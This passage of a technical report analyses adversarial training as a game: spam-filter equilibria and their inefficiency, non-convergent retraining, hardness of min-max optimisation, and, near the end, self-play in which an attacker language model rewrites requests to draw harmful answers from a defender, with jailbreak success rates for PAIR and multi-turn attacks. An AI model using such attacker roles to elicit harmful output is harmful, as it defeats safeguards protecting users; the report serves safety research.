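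*Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) connects quantal response to a wider model in which each player has a temperature. As the temperature rises, the player's choices go from nearly optimal to almost random. The model gives formulas for typical outcomes when the payoffs are random and the number of strategies is large, and these match numerical results for games of moderate size. But the formulas rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and Ichikawa does not prove that its key steps are valid here. The model also covers only zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value, so it cannot be used to choose between the two filters.

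*Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping only the equilibria that remain equilibria after any sufficiently small change to the game. The paper measures the size of a change by how much it alters the gradients of the payoffs. If it used the payoffs themselves, an arbitrarily small change could destroy any equilibrium, because a tiny bump in a payoff function can still be steep.

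This test eliminates the mixed equilibrium in the filter game, because almost any change in the costs shifts its probabilities. Both pure equilibria pass. A player who deviates from either one loses at least 1, so deviating still loses if each cost changes by less than 1/2.

The test can also reject a unique equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium must be an extreme point of the strategy space, such as a corner. In the spam game of Brückner and colleagues, the unique equilibrium can lie well inside the permitted region when the caps on the weights and emails are large. A small change in the costs then moves the equilibrium slightly, so it fails the test. This requirement is too strict for a provider that only needs its filter to remain nearly optimal.

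## When an equilibrium is worse for both players

Choosing among equilibria helps only if at least one is good. In some games, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than another outcome would, so it is not Pareto optimal.

In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium can be worse for both players than another outcome, even if they randomise, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The standard adversarial training game is zero-sum, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, even one in which the classifier mislabels every input.

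The sum of the payoffs is not essential, because it changes if one player's costs are expressed in different units. As *zero sum is a misnomer* points out, all outcomes still lie on a line with negative slope when one player's payoff is plotted against the other's. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if the players never agree on which of two outcomes is better. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that every such game is a zero-sum game with rescaled and shifted payoffs. A gap between equilibrium and Pareto optimality therefore requires at least two outcomes that both players rank the same way.

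A game with the same equilibria as a zero-sum game can still have an equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates out a "nonstrategic" part of each player's payoff, which depends only on what the others do. Changing this part does not affect the equilibria but can change which outcomes are Pareto optimal. The detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues differs from a zero-sum game only by the penalty for false alarms, which the attacker cannot influence. In the earlier example with a weaker and a stronger attack, the lenient equilibrium gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1.5. If the defender flagged nobody and the attacker used the stronger attack only a quarter of the time, the attacker would get 1.25 and the defender −1.25. Both players gain because there are no false alarms. This outcome is not an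 equilibrium, because an attacker who is never flagged would always choose the stronger attack.

### A filter and a sender who both lose

A small change to the earlier table of filters and spam widens the gap. Suppose disguised spam gets past the light filter so easily that the sender's cost there is 0 instead of 2. Each cell gives the provider's cost, then the sender's.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
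|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Strict filter | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

Disguising spam now lowers the sender's cost from 1 to 0 against the light filter and from 5 to 3 against the strict one. The sender therefore always disguises spam, and the provider's best response is the strict filter. This is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and each player has a cost of 3. Each would have a cost of 1 with the light filter and plain spam.

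The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but only the sender gains by deviating from the better outcome. The provider would use the light filter if it could count on plain spam. In the original table, the provider could bring about the better outcome by committing to the light filter first. Here the sender would respond to that commitment with disguised spam, and the provider's cost would be 5. A provider that moves first therefore chooses the strict filter, and the costs are again 3 and 3. The sender could bring about the better outcome by committing to plain spam, but the provider has little reason to believe such a commitment.

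Repetition can make the promise credible. Suppose the provider uses the light filter until it sees disguised spam and then switches to the strict one for good. Disguising saves the sender 1 in the current round and costs it 2 in every later round. If the sender values each round's cost at $\delta$ times that of the round before, plain spam is the better choice when

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}\le\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta},$$

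which means $\delta\ge 1/3$. This works for a single sender that the provider can recognise. If thousands of spammers face the same filter, each can disguise its messages without much effect on the provider's next decision.

It would also work to penalize the sender for disguising spam, by adding more than 2 to its cost each time and leaving all other costs unchanged. Plain spam then has a lower cost for the sender than disguised spam against either filter, and the only equilibrium is the light filter with plain spam. The sender never incurs the penalty in this equilibrium and benefits from it, since its cost falls from 3 to 1.

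The gap can be much larger. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) describes a two-player game in which one outcome gives each player a payoff of 100, while the two equilibria give payoffs of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The better equilibrium has an average payoff of 2, so its efficiency is 2%. The paper's main aim is to raise efficiency by slightly modifying the game, much as the penalty does here. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) discusses how measures of inefficiency can guide the design of networks and other systems. A common measure for costs is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the filter game, it is 6/2 = 3.

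### Why smooth games usually have a gap

In games with continuous choices, a gap is the normal case. Let $(\theta^*,a^*)$ be an equilibrium at which neither player is up against a limit, such as a cap on the weights, and suppose both costs are smooth. Each player's cost is then flat in that player's own choice:

$$\nabla_\theta c_C=0,\qquad \nabla_a c_A=0.$$

But the classifier's cost usually still changes with the attack, and the adversary's with the classifier. If both players make small changes $d\theta$ and $da$, the costs change by approximately

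$$dc_C\approx\nabla_a c_C\cdot da,\qquad dc_A\approx\nabla_\theta c_A\cdot d\theta.$$

Suppose neither of these cross-gradients is zero. If the players move by $da=-t\,\nabla_a c_C$ and $d\theta=-t\,\nabla_\theta c_A$ for a small $t>0$, the other player's move lowers each player's cost in proportion to $t$, while the player's own move raises it only in proportion to $t^2$. Both costs therefore fall when $t$ is small enough, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

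In a zero-sum game, $c_A=-c_C$, so the classifier's cost is flat in the attack wherever the adversary's cost is, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The cross-gradients therefore vanish where both players' own gradients do, and neither player can lower the other's cost to first order by changing its own strategy.

Dubey (1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, turned this familiar idea into a general theorem. The working-paper version, Dubey (1983), illustrates it with an example credited to Rogawski. One player chooses the horizontal coordinate of a point in a square, the other chooses the vertical coordinate, and each wants the point to be as close as possible to its own target. Suppose the targets are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7), numbers chosen here for illustration. Each player sets its coordinate to match its own target, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.7), and the squared distances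 to the targets are 0.16 and 0.36. Both players would do better at (0.5, 0.5), where each squared distance is 0.13.

If both targets lie below and to the left of the square, both players choose 0. The corner they reach is the closest point in the square to each target, and it remains so if the targets move slightly. Corners therefore need separate treatment.

Dubey's theorem covers games with any finite number of players and twice continuously differentiable payoffs. By the theorem, an equilibrium of a typical game can be Pareto optimal only if at least one player is at a corner of its strategy set. "Typical" means that a typical game stays typical under any sufficiently small change in the payoffs, and that an arbitrarily small change can make any exception typical. Zero-sum games can be exceptions, because their equilibria are always Pareto optimal, even when no player is at a corner.

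An equilibrium at a corner can still fail to be Pareto optimal, as with the strict filter and disguised spam. When players randomise among finitely many options, the corners are the pure strategies, so in a typical game an equilibrium in which everyone randomises is inefficient. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, describe the exceptions for two players. Suppose both players use all their options with positive probability and no joint change would make both strictly better off. Then either all the payoff pairs lie on a line with negative slope, as in a zero-sum game, or one player's payoff is the same in every outcome. If the players use only some of their options, the result applies to the game restricted to the options they use.

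This limits what randomising can achieve. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium in which both players randomise is usually not Pareto optimal. For example, both players in the original filter game would prefer the light filter with plain spam to the mixed equilibrium.

### The gap in Nash logistic regression

Nash logistic regression has a unique equilibrium when its penalties are strong enough, but uniqueness does not guarantee that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal. Dubey's theorem does not settle whether it is, because the model's costs have a special form and might be an exception. The derivation below is original to this report and does not come from Brückner and colleagues.

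Let $z_i=\theta^\top x'_i$ be the score of altered email $i$. At an equilibrium where the caps on the weights and emails have no effect, the cross-gradients are

$$\nabla_{x'_i}c_C=-u_i\,y_i\,\sigma(-y_iz_i)\,\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta c_A=\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(z_i)\,x'_i.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is never zero, so the first expression is non-zero unless the filter's weights are all zero. The second is easier to interpret when all emails have equal weight. The slopes of the two players' losses are the same for honest email and differ by exactly 1 for spam. Since $\nabla_\theta c_C$ is zero at the equilibrium, it follows that

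$$\nabla_\theta c_A=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}x'_i-\rho_C\,\theta.$$

This is zero only if the sum of the altered spam messages, divided by $n$, equals $\rho_C\theta$ in every coordinate. A small change in the data would normally break this equality. When the equality does not hold and the filter has any non-zero weights, both players can lower their costs by changing their choices together. The provider's cost falls if the sender moves spam back along $\theta$, undoing some of the disguise, and moves honest email further in the opposite direction. In return, the provider changes the filter to lower the sender's cost.

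A numerical example has a single feature, with one spam message at 2 and one honest email at −1, equal weights, and both penalties set to 1. These penalties satisfy the condition for a unique equilibrium.

| | Equilibrium | After a joint change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's weight | 0.474 | 0.460 |
| Altered spam | 1.673 | 1.770 |
| Altered honest email | −1.173 | −1.220 |
| Provider's cost | 0.526 | 0.515 |
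| Sender's cost | 0.844 | 0.841 |

The provider gains about 2% and the sender about 0.3%. Part of the provider's gain comes from the penalty on the filter's weight, which is a modelling device and not a real expense, but the provider's loss on the two emails also falls, from 0.413 to 0.409. The example shows that a gap exists, but not how large it would be in a real spam filter.

### Four combinations of filter and sender

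An experiment by Brückner and colleagues comes close to measuring such a gap. They combined two filters, one trained in the ordinary way and one from the Nash equilibrium, with two senders, one that left its emails unaltered and one that made the equilibrium changes. They simulated the sender because they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium. In each of 100 repetitions, the provider and the sender worked from separate samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. The table gives the average F-measures for logistic regression.

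| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered | Nash filter, unaltered | Nash filter, altered | Ordinary filter, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.958 |
| Authors' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.955 |

The columns correspond to the four cells of the filter game, ordered from the provider's best outcome in that game to its worst. The F-measures decrease in the same order, apart from a near tie in the first row. The provider does best when neither side prepares for the other. When both play the equilibrium, the F-measure is 0.011 to 0.049 lower. The pattern is the same for the support vector machines, with differences of 0.011 to 0.025. But once the sender alters its emails, the Nash filter does better than the ordinary one in all four collections,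 so the provider has good reason to prepare.

These figures describe only the provider's side. To show that both players would gain if neither prepared, Brückner and colleagues would also have had to report the sender's cost in each combination. The sender would avoid the cost of altering its emails, but the ordinary filter might block more of its spam, so it may well prefer the equilibrium. The F-measure doesn't show whether the sender would gain, because it falls both when more spam gets through, which helps the sender, and when the filter blocks more honest email, which hurts the sender.

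### Different objectives in adversarial training

In image classification, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives the two players different objectives for another reason. Developers train classifiers with a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, instead of the error count. With suitable scaling, this loss is an upper bound on the error count, so minimising it makes sense for the defender. Maximising it makes less sense for the attacker, because a high upper bound does not mean that the classifier has made an error.

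Their example compares two outputs of a classifier. Suppose there are ten classes and, using illustrative numbers, one permitted change to an image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. Another permitted change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second change causes an error. But the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and the image is still classified correctly.

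Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. If $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, their problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \eta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

The attacker maximises the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If any permitted change to the input causes an error, maximising this loss finds one. Gao and colleagues used the margin loss for both players, and the earlier counterexample to their accuracy claim arose because the defender also minimised it. Here the defender minimises cross-entropy instead. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains another, and the defender still moves first.

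They write that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier, which is too strong. If the attacker finds the highest surrogate loss for each image, the average of those losses is still an upper bound on the error rate under attack, because the surrogate is never below the error count. The new objective gives a tighter bound, since it evaluates the same loss at a change to the image that need not maximise it. Reducing either upper bound does not guarantee fewer errors.

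The mismatch does not arise with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the wrong class becomes more probable, and both objectives favour the same attack. With ten classes, a loss above $\log 10$, or about 2.30, implies an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/10 and some other class must have a higher probability. A misleading attack like the one in the example is possible only at lower losses.

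Robey and colleagues search for the best attack by running a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeping the change with the largest lead. They call this method BETA and adversarial training with it BETA-AT. On CIFAR-10, it requires nine searches per image instead of one. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 and compared BETA-AT with ordinary adversarial training by PGD and two variants of it, TRADES and MART. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. "Best" is the version that early stopping selects on separate validation images, and "last" is the one at the end of training. APGD is an adaptive form of PGD.

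| Training method | Unaltered, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 47.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

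BETA-AT differs from the other methods mainly at the end of training. The others show robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate, then declines. BETA-AT's accuracy hardly declines. With early stopping, however, its advantage under APGD mostly disappears.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong surrogate. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because BETA-AT changes both the attacker's objective and the number of searches per image. Training with nine cross-entropy searches, each aimed at a different wrong class, would help separate the two effects.

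They also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, on nine leading robust models. The measured accuracies differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, although BETA used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. An existing targeted version of APGD with the same 30 steps did at least as well as BETA on every model. Much of BETA's benefit may therefore come from aiming at each wrong class in turn.

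The paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2024, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates its argument in a chapter with the same title as the paper. Robey and colleagues point to related work by Mianjy and Arora, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. Mianjy and Arora consider only two classes, but they prove that training converges.

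This game is non-zero-sum in a narrower sense than the spam game. The attacker still wants errors and the defender still wants to avoid them, and only the functions they optimise differ. In the ten-class example, the change that causes an error scores better on both functions than the change that fails, because it gives the wrong class a larger lead and lowers the cross-entropy. It is therefore a Pareto improvement in surrogate costs, but the defender would be worse off because its network would now mislabel the image. A joint gain in surrogate costs is worth having only if it also improves the outcomes the players care about.

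### Accuracy and robustness within one player

Researchers also use "Pareto optimal" to describe a defender's tradeoff between accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under attack. A classifier is Pareto optimal in this sense if no other available classifier is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Both measures are of the defender's performance, so the comparison does not include the attacker's payoff.

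The results for BETA-AT illustrate this trade-off. As the number of attack steps in training rises from 5 to 10 to 20, the best networks' accuracy on unaltered images falls from 87.0% to 85.4% to 82.1%, while their accuracy under APGD rises from 41.4% to 44.3% to 45.3%. None of the three networks beats another on both measures, so a developer has to choose between them based on how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do.

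An outcome can be Pareto optimal between the players but not between accuracy and robustness, or the reverse. For example, Frank's thresholds at 0 and 0.2 have the same adversarial risk, but the threshold at 0.2 makes more errors on unaltered data. It is therefore a worse choice for the defender, even though it is part of an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal between the players. Conversely, a filter may offer the best available combination of accuracy and robustness while the provider and the sender are stuck at a cost of 3 each.

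Suppose the defender's cost includes its error rate on unaltered data, while the attacker cares only about errors under attack. The extra cost depends only on the classifier, as the cost of false alarms does in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, and it leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged. But both players may now do better than at equilibrium if the attacker holds back and the defender gives up some robustness for better accuracy on unaltered data.

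### Should a defender want the attacker to gain?

Under the Pareto criterion, a lower cost for the spammer is a benefit, but a provider may reasonably disagree. One way to model this is to subtract $w$ times the spammer's cost from the provider's, so that the spammer's gains count as a harm to the provider. In the modified filter game, the provider's adjusted cost is $3-3w$ at the equilibrium and $1-w$ with the light filter and plain spam. The provider prefers the second outcome when $w$ is below 1, is indifferent at $w=1$, and prefers the equilibrium when $w$ is above 1, even though its own unadjusted cost is higher there.

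Even a provider that cares only about its own costs should check who else an agreement would affect. An agreement that makes spam cheaper may attract more spammers, an effect that a game with a fixed number of messages leaves out. Recipients are not players in the game, so their interests count only as far as the provider's cost reflects them.

The spam game also combines honest and dishonest senders into one player. In the numerical example for Nash logistic regression, the sender's total cost falls, but only the spammer benefits. The cost from the spam message falls from 0.610 to 0.604, while the cost from the honest email rises from 0.234 to 0.238, because the honest sender has to alter its email more and gets little in return. If the two senders were separate players, this joint change would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

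In the detection game, by contrast, the outcome that both players prefer also benefits honest users, because the defender flags none of them. That outcome is hard to enforce because the defender would have to rely on the attacker's restraint.

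## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

An equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium under mild conditions but gives no practical way to compute one. A training procedure may circle an equilibrium indefinitely, or stop at a point where one player could still gain a great deal by changing strategy.

### A linear game in which retraining cycles

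This can happen even with linear classifiers. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a problem with two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, in which the classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Once the label is fixed, the features are independent of each other, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The adversary can change every feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The game is zero-sum, with the loss of a support vector machine:

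$$L(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top a(x,y))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relationship with the label. All other features are robust.

They model adversarial training as alternating best responses. The adversary finds the worst attack on the current classifier, the classifier retrains fully on the attacked data, and these steps repeat. As in the logistic game of Bose and colleagues, the worst attack moves each input to $x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$.

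When a feature with mean $\mu_i=0.01$ among positive examples has a positive weight, an attack with a budget of 0.02 lowers that mean to −0.01, and a positive weight no longer helps the retrained classifier. If the new weight is negative, the next attack raises the mean from 0.01 to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never has the same sign in two consecutive rounds. Because the loss is convex and the features are independent given the label, replacing one feature with its mean cannot raise the expected loss. If that mean points away from the label, changing a positive weight on the feature to zero cannot raise the loss either. It also lowers the penalty on large weights, so a weight of zero is strictly better.

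A weight that changes sign or drops to zero moves by at least its own size, so the classifier can converge only if its weights on non-robust features shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which these weights may not shrink to zero. One robust feature equals the label with probability $p$, and many non-robust features each carry a little information about it. The non-robust features keep a substantial share of the weight in every round, so training never converges, provided that $p$ is not too high, $\varepsilon$ is more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature, and both the number of these features and the penalty $\lambda$ are large enough.

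The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the adversary shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ but each non-robust feature only by its mean, so that the non-robust features average zero for both labels. By the same convexity argument, the classifier's best response gives them zero weight. The adversary then has no reason to change its attack, because altering a feature with zero weight does not increase the classifier's loss.

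The equilibrium classifier is unique, although there may be several equilibrium attacks. Since equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, the classifiers from any two equilibria are both best responses to the same attack. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex in $\theta$, so that attack has only one best response and the two classifiers are the same. This classifier is robust because it ignores every non-robust feature, but it may still be inaccurate.

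Because the game has an equilibrium, the same classifier also solves the min-max problem. Balcan and colleagues found it by inserting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimising the result directly. On synthetic data and on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, they compared this method with alternating training.

| Test | Alternating | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, unaltered | 100% | 70% |
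| Synthetic data, under attack | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, budget 64/255, round 10 | about 20% | about 80% |
| MNIST, budget 96/255 | 0% | about 50% |

The synthetic data had 2,000 features, and a robust feature was right 70% of the time, which explains the direct method's accuracy. The alternating method combined many weak features to classify unaltered data perfectly, but it failed completely under attack. On MNIST, both methods fell to 0% accuracy at an attack budget of 128/255.

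These results are evidence against fully retraining the defender after each attack, but weaker evidence against adversarial training as developers usually practise it, with a fresh attack for every gradient step. In the linear game, as long as no weight is zero, the gradient against the current worst attack is also the gradient of the direct objective, so taking one step per attack is equivalent to the direct method. In the MNIST experiment, the two methods likewise had similar accuracy under attack with one gradient step per round. Adding one more step per round lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by almost 20.

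### Which solutions are hard to find

The direct method works because a linear classifier has a simple formula for its worst attack. Without such structure, even a much weaker solution than a Nash equilibrium can be out of reach. Suppose that $L$ is smooth and that each player chooses $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A natural goal is a pair $(\theta,a)$ at which neither player can gain more than $\delta$ to first order:

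$$\nabla_\theta L^\top(\theta-\theta')\le\delta\ \text{ for all }\theta',\qquad \nabla_a L^\top(a'-a)\le\delta\ \text{ for all }a'.$$

These are the points, up to the tolerance, where gradient descent-ascent stops moving. In that method, the classifier steps down the loss gradient and the adversary steps up it.

Every pure equilibrium satisfies these conditions, but so do many other points. In the game with loss $(\theta-a)^2$, every pair with $\theta=a$ satisfies them because both gradients are zero, although none of these pairs is an equilibrium. The conditions are also weaker than those that define the local minimax points of Jin and colleagues. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a stationary point exists, so the only difficulty is finding it.

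Computer scientists measure this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Its standard example is a huge network of one-way paths, described by two small circuits that compute the next and previous points. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the other end of that path or either end of another. Such an end always exists, but following the path can take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is also in PPAD, and no fast method is known for either problem.

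Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved the first results of this kind for zero-sum games with smooth payoffs. Their proof of PPAD-hardness needed joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended it to bilinear payoffs. Adversarial training has no joint constraints, since the attack does not affect the cap on the weights and the weights do not affect the attack budget. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved PPAD-hardness without joint constraints.

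| Source | Problem | Constraints | Payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Decide whether a min-max point exists, even approximately | Linear | Smooth | NP-hard |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Find an approximate local min-max point | Joint | Smooth | PPAD-complete |
| *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* | Find a local min-max point | Joint, different for each player | Bilinear | PPAD-hard |
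| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | Find an approximate stationary point | Separate, every number between 0 and 1 | Smooth | PPAD-hard |

The bilinear result depends entirely on the constraints. With separate linear constraints, a bilinear zero-sum game is easy to solve by linear programming.

Hardness proofs for general-sum games often make one player imitate the other. This fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode a logic circuit in the distance between the two players' numbers. A large distance at a node stands for 1 and a small one for 0. They build the payoff so that a stationary point usually gives every gate a correct output, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem. If some node fails, the two players' numbers at that node must be close together, and those numbers solve a second PPAD-hard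 problem built into the payoff.

The result holds even when $1/\delta$ and the constants that bound the payoff and its gradients grow only polynomially with $d$. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find these points in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\delta$. Ordinary minimisation is much easier because each step of gradient descent lowers the same loss, so the process must eventually slow down. In a min-max problem, one player's step can undo the other's progress. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD, that there is an exponential gap between the two problems for algorithms that learn about the payoff only by querying it at chosen points.

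These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every smooth payoff, but not that an image classifier's loss is one of the hard cases. When neither player's constraints depend on the other's strategy, many algorithms converge in polynomial time if the payoff is concave in the adversary's strategy, even if it is nonconvex in the classifier's. Whether a particular game is tractable therefore depends on structure that the hardness proofs do not assume.

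### Wide networks with a simple game underneath

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, identify one such structure. Each player trains a network, $F_\theta$ or $G_\phi$, and the loss depends on the weights only through the networks' outputs on fixed training data:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=I_1(F_\theta)+I_2(F_\theta,G_\phi)-I_3(G_\phi).$$

$I_1$ and $I_3$ are smooth and strongly convex in the outputs, and $I_2$ is bilinear in them. The loss is therefore convex in the first network's outputs and concave in the second's, but it is usually neither convex nor concave in the weights. Researchers call this a hidden convex-concave game.

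A hidden game of this kind does not automatically make training succeed. Suppose that the players' outputs are single numbers $u$ and $v$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(u-1)^2+uv-\tfrac12v^2.$$

The only equilibrium in the outputs is $u=v=\tfrac12$. Now let the first player control $u$ through two weights, with $u=w_1w_2$. If both weights and $v$ are zero, all the gradients are zero and training stops, even though the first player could lower the loss from $\tfrac12$ to 0 by changing both weights to 1. The Nash gap is $\tfrac12$, and it arises entirely because $u$ is a product of weights.

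Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis avoid such points with very wide networks that start from random Gaussian weights. With high probability, small changes to these weights can move the outputs on the training data in any direction. While this holds, the gradients with respect to the weights vanish only where the gradients with respect to the outputs do, namely at the equilibrium. The harder part of the proof shows that training stays close enough to its starting point to preserve this property.

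Their algorithm is alternating gradient descent-ascent, in which one player takes a step and the other then responds to the updated network. Simultaneous steps can diverge. With the loss $\theta a$, for example, each simultaneous step of size $s$ multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $1+s^2$.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. With $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, the required width is of order

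$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\mu$ measures the strong convexity of the hidden game. The algorithm then brings the Nash gap below any chosen tolerance, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the inverse tolerance. Because the Nash gap counts every possible deviation, this is a guarantee about a global equilibrium and not just a stationary point.

Ordinary adversarial training does not meet these conditions, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list it as a motivating application. The main obstacle is that their analysis assumes both players' networks receive fixed inputs and interact only through a bilinear term in their outputs. In adversarial training, the adversary's output becomes the classifier's input and passes through all its layers, so the loss is generally not concave in the attack. The required width is also impractical. For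 the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values, $n^3/d$ is about 41 billion hidden units, before counting $\mu^2$ and the constants.

They also study a game in which the players choose inputs to two fixed networks, and prove that the same algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium when the networks' weights are random. This game is closer to an attack on a finished model, but the proof does not cover networks with trained weights.

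### One language model in both roles

Researchers now also train language models as attackers and defenders. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a third model judges the result. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model for both roles and call the method Self-RedTeam. The defender earns $h$ for a harmless response and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also earns $r$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses $r$ if it does the opposite. Its total payoff is

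| | Harmless answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | $h-r$ | $h+r$ | $-h-r$ |
| Benign request | $h+r$ | $h-r$ | $-h+r$ |

The outcome payoffs are zero-sum, because the attacker's is the negative of the defender's. The full game is not zero-sum, because both roles also get rewards for using the right output format, and the attacker gets another for keeping the request's original intent.

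Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified zero-sum game in which a harmful response gives the defender −1 and a refusal gives 0. They prove that if the attacker's and defender's policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every request. If some request produced a harmful response, the attacker could send it every time, so the defender's payoff at equilibrium would be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing every request, so the policies would not be an equilibrium.

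The argument carries over to the payoffs in the table only if $h>r$. Otherwise, when the judge considers a request benign, the defender gets at least as high a payoff from a harmful answer as from a refusal.

The proof also treats the defender's response to a request as a single answer, whereas a language model usually samples from many. With sampling, the argument shows only that the average payoff is never negative. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which the best possible response is a refusal, worth 0. For some other request, the defender gives a useful answer worth 1 with probability 0.6 and a harmful one worth −1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch, and the defender loses nothing from the harmful answers because the attacker never sends that request. This is an equilibrium in which 40% of the answers to one request would be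 harmful.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. They interpret the additional rewards as penalties that approximate constraints on the players. Infinitely strong penalties would recover the constrained zero-sum game, but actual training uses finite ones.

In the experiments, the defender's rate of harmless responses to its own attacker levelled off near 100% during training. Other attacks were more successful. On Qwen2.5-14B, training cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack, from 21.8% to 10.8%. A multi-turn attack still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The game covers only single exchanges, so the multi-turn result doesn't show how close the players are to an equilibrium of that game. It does show that an equilibrium may guarantee little against an attacker with options the game left out.

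### Separate models with different aims

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, with a method called AdvGame. The defender gets a higher reward for answering benign requests helpfully and for deflecting harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender does the reverse, answering a harmful request or deflecting a benign one. Both players' objectives also include a penalty for moving away from their starting models.

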